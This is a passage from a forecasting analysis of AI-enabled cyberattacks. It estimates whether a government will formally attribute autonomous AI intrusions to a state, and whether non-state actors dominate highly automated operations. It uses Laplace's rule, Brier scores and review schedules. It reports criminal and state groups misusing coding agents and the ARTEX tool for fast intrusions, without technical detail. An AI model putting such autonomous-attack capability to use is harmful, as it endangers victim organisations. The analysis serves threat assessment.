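> prior odds 1:1 × 3 = 3:1, or 75%

The FBI's silence the next day is only weak evidence. The bureau might well have kept quiet about culprits even if it were preparing an accusation, so a ratio of 0.9 seems fair. That makes the odds 2.7 to 1, or 73%.

Governments sometimes discover a campaign before any company does, so the forecast needs a route for that. Ukraine's CERT-UA linked the LAMEHUG malware to a Russian military group in the same alert that described it, and that case didn't count for this question only because it was at level 3. More governments now have victims of their own, and Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, lists recent incidents in Canada and Ghana and at the European Commission. Canadian officials described intrusions that went from choosing a target to privileged cloud access in under three hours,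 and Microsoft described Storm-0940 the same way. Giving this route a one-in-four chance, independent of the others, raises the forecast from 73% to 80%.

The forecast is 80%, with a range of 60% to 90%. The range comes from repeating the same steps with starting points of 24% and 71%. The likelihood ratio of 3 and the one-in-four figure for governments that move first are both guesses. The weakest assumption is that politics won't stop the US government from saying formally what its officials already say anonymously. CISA's alert of 30 November described "numerous incidents" without attributing them to anyone.

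### Will most highly automated cases be non-state?

> Will non-state actors be behind more than half of the level 5 and 6 operations that AI developers and security companies first describe on their own websites in 2027? Unattributed operations count as non-state. If the evidence supports two levels, the lower one counts. If fewer than ten operations qualify, the question is void.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating a probability from a few cases:

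> (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case of each kind, so a handful of real cases can never produce an estimate of 0% or 100%. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, the ShinyHunters affiliates, the thief who attacked AI companies and the French-speaking hacktivist ran the three most autonomous operations, and all were non-state. Adding the Russian espionage operator makes three non-state cases out of four, so the rule gives a 67% chance (4 ÷ 6) that the next case is non-state. If the Changsha group with the two undergraduates is counted as a fifth case and belongs to a state, the chance falls to 57% (4 ÷ 7).

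Those figures give the chance that the *next* case is non-state, but the forecast is about most of a year's cases. The rule assumes that, before anyone looked, every non-state share from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance that the true share is above half equals the chance that, if you toss one more fair coin than there are cases, the number of heads is no higher than the number of non-state cases. For three non-state cases out of four, that is the chance of at most three heads from five coins, which is 26 in 32, or 81%.

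| How to count the record | Non-state cases | Next case is non-state | True share is above half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's September report | 3 of 4 | 67% | 81% |
| The same, with the student group as a state case | 3 of 5 | 57% | 66% |
| Whole sheet, by the question's rules | 8 of 10 | 75% | 97% |
| The same, with all four unattributed cases as states | 4 of 10 | 42% | 27% |
| Whole sheet, including cases scored "4 or 5" | 9 of 14 | 63% | 85% |
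| The same, plus five more groups that used ARTEX | 10 of 19 | 52% | 59% |

The last row needs explaining. Microsoft named six groups that have abused ARTEX, and only Storm-0940 was already on the sheet. Four of the other five work for China or North Korea. The fifth, Storm-3358, is after money and began attacking the financial sector in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). It isn't clear that all of them reached level 5, so the question's rules exclude them for now. If Microsoft writes each one up in detail in 2027, they will look much more like the last row than the third.

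### What small and related samples do

In a small sample, one decision about one group can move the result by ten points, as the student group does in Anthropic's report. With 30 non-state cases out of 40, one more state case would move the result by less than two points. The sheet will probably reach that size some time in 2027.

A more serious problem is that the cases aren't independent. Anthropic picked all the September cases, and the autumn's state cases mostly involve ARTEX. Cases that share a publisher or a tool carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and Laplace's rule doesn't account for this. A rough correction is to treat the sample as half as big, so that eight of ten becomes four of five. This lowers the chance for the next case only from 75% to 71%, but it lowers the chance that the true share is above half from the 97% in the table to 89%.

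Some new cases will also be hard to score. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that Chinese attackers had used against governments in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan and financial firms on three continents. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) calls the campaign espionage, but the attackers also used a payment platform to steal website administrators' passwords. They used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to rework exploits and make phishing pages, which could be level 2 or level 4. Scorers can read the answer they want into a case like this, so two people should score each one separately.

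### Delay and indicators

The 2026 record is probably missing some quiet state cases that will appear in 2027 reports. Suppose companies have so far described nine-tenths of the past year's non-state operations and two-thirds of the state ones. The nine non-state and five state cases in the fifth row would then represent 10 and 7.5 actual cases, and the chance that the next case is non-state would drop from 63% to 56%. Microsoft and CrowdStrike described their Chinese cases within weeks, so the real difference in reporting between state and non-state cases may be smaller.

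Missing attributions have the opposite effect, because the question counts those cases as non-state. Four of the ten cases in the third row have no known sponsor. The FBI's December notice doesn't include the number of incidents or the names of victims, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). If investigators are overwhelmed next year, as Greig's account of recent weeks suggests, the number of unattributed cases will grow and the answer will move towards yes, even if states are responsible for many of them.

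The indicators on the watch list mostly show that there will be more cases, not who will be behind them. The Hacker News reports that 7,596 of the 8,427 ARTEX control panels in one set of internet scans first appeared after the developer took the code down, though some belong to researchers. Otto cites Google's count of 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. More cases make a void result less likely, but these numbers are no reason to move the forecast towards either amateurs or state operators.

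The strict count gives a probability of yes well over 80%, even after the correction for related cases. The wider count, which includes Microsoft's groups, gives 59%, and late-arriving state cases lower that figure. Combining these results takes judgement, and a forecast of 65%, with a range of 45% to 85%, seems about right. The rule on unattributed cases matters more than any of the arithmetic. The fourth row suggests that the opposite rule would probably change the answer to no.

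### Scoring

The Brier score measures how close a probability was to the outcome. The forecaster writes the outcome as 1 for yes and 0 for no, subtracts it from the probability and squares the result. Lower scores are better. If a government does name a state, the 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If none does, it scores 0.64. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so can expect an average score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). Saying 100% instead would score 0 four times in five and 1 the rest of the time, which averages 0.20.

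Suppose the attribution question resolves yes and the question about non-state cases resolves no. The scores are 0.04 and 0.42, with an average of 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to both. With only two questions, that could easily be bad luck, so it isn't enough to judge the method. Thirty or more questions with the same rules would be more informative, particularly when compared with a baseline that repeats last year's share. Averaging the forecast's score over every day the question was open is also better than scoring only the final forecast, which would reward a forecaster who said 50% all year and switched to 95% when the news broke.

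### Reviewing the forecasts in 2027

The forecaster would hold four reviews, at the end of February, May, September and November, the months in which Google published in 2026. At each one, the forecaster adds the new cases, saves a dated copy of the sheet, goes through the watch list and writes down the reason for any change. Between reviews, the numbers should change only after a big event, such as an indictment that describes an AI agent or a case that crosses a threshold on the list. For example, if investigators confirmed two novices at level 5, and the forecaster thought this twice as likely in a year when most cases are non-state as in a year when they are not, the 65% would become 79%.

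The attribution forecast also has to fall as time passes without an accusation. An 80% chance over 13 months is equivalent to a steady rate of about 0.12 accusations a month. If there have been none by early July, with six months left, the forecast should be about 52%. By the end of September, with three months left, it should be 31%, and probably less, since almost ten quiet months would suggest that the original estimate of the rate was too high. Forecasters often forget to make these changes and keep an old number until the last week.

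New company reports give an early check on the rate. At five state campaigns in 13 months, the chance that companies report five or more new ones by early March is below 1%, so if they do, the pace has picked up and both forecasts need redoing. The chance that they report none by early July is about 7%. If that happens, states are more likely to have moved to models and methods that companies can't see than to have stopped.

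Some warning signs point to a problem with the forecast more than a change in AI misuse. If more than half of the level 5 cases have no known sponsor by the May review, the question about non-state cases mostly measures how hard attribution has become. If one company supplies most of the cases, its decisions about what to publish largely determine the answer. If two scorers keep disagreeing about whether cases are level 4 or level 5, they need a clearer rule, but it should go into a new question because changing the rule halfway through a question is cheating. A forecaster who has raised the same number at three reviews in a row probably raised it too little at the first.
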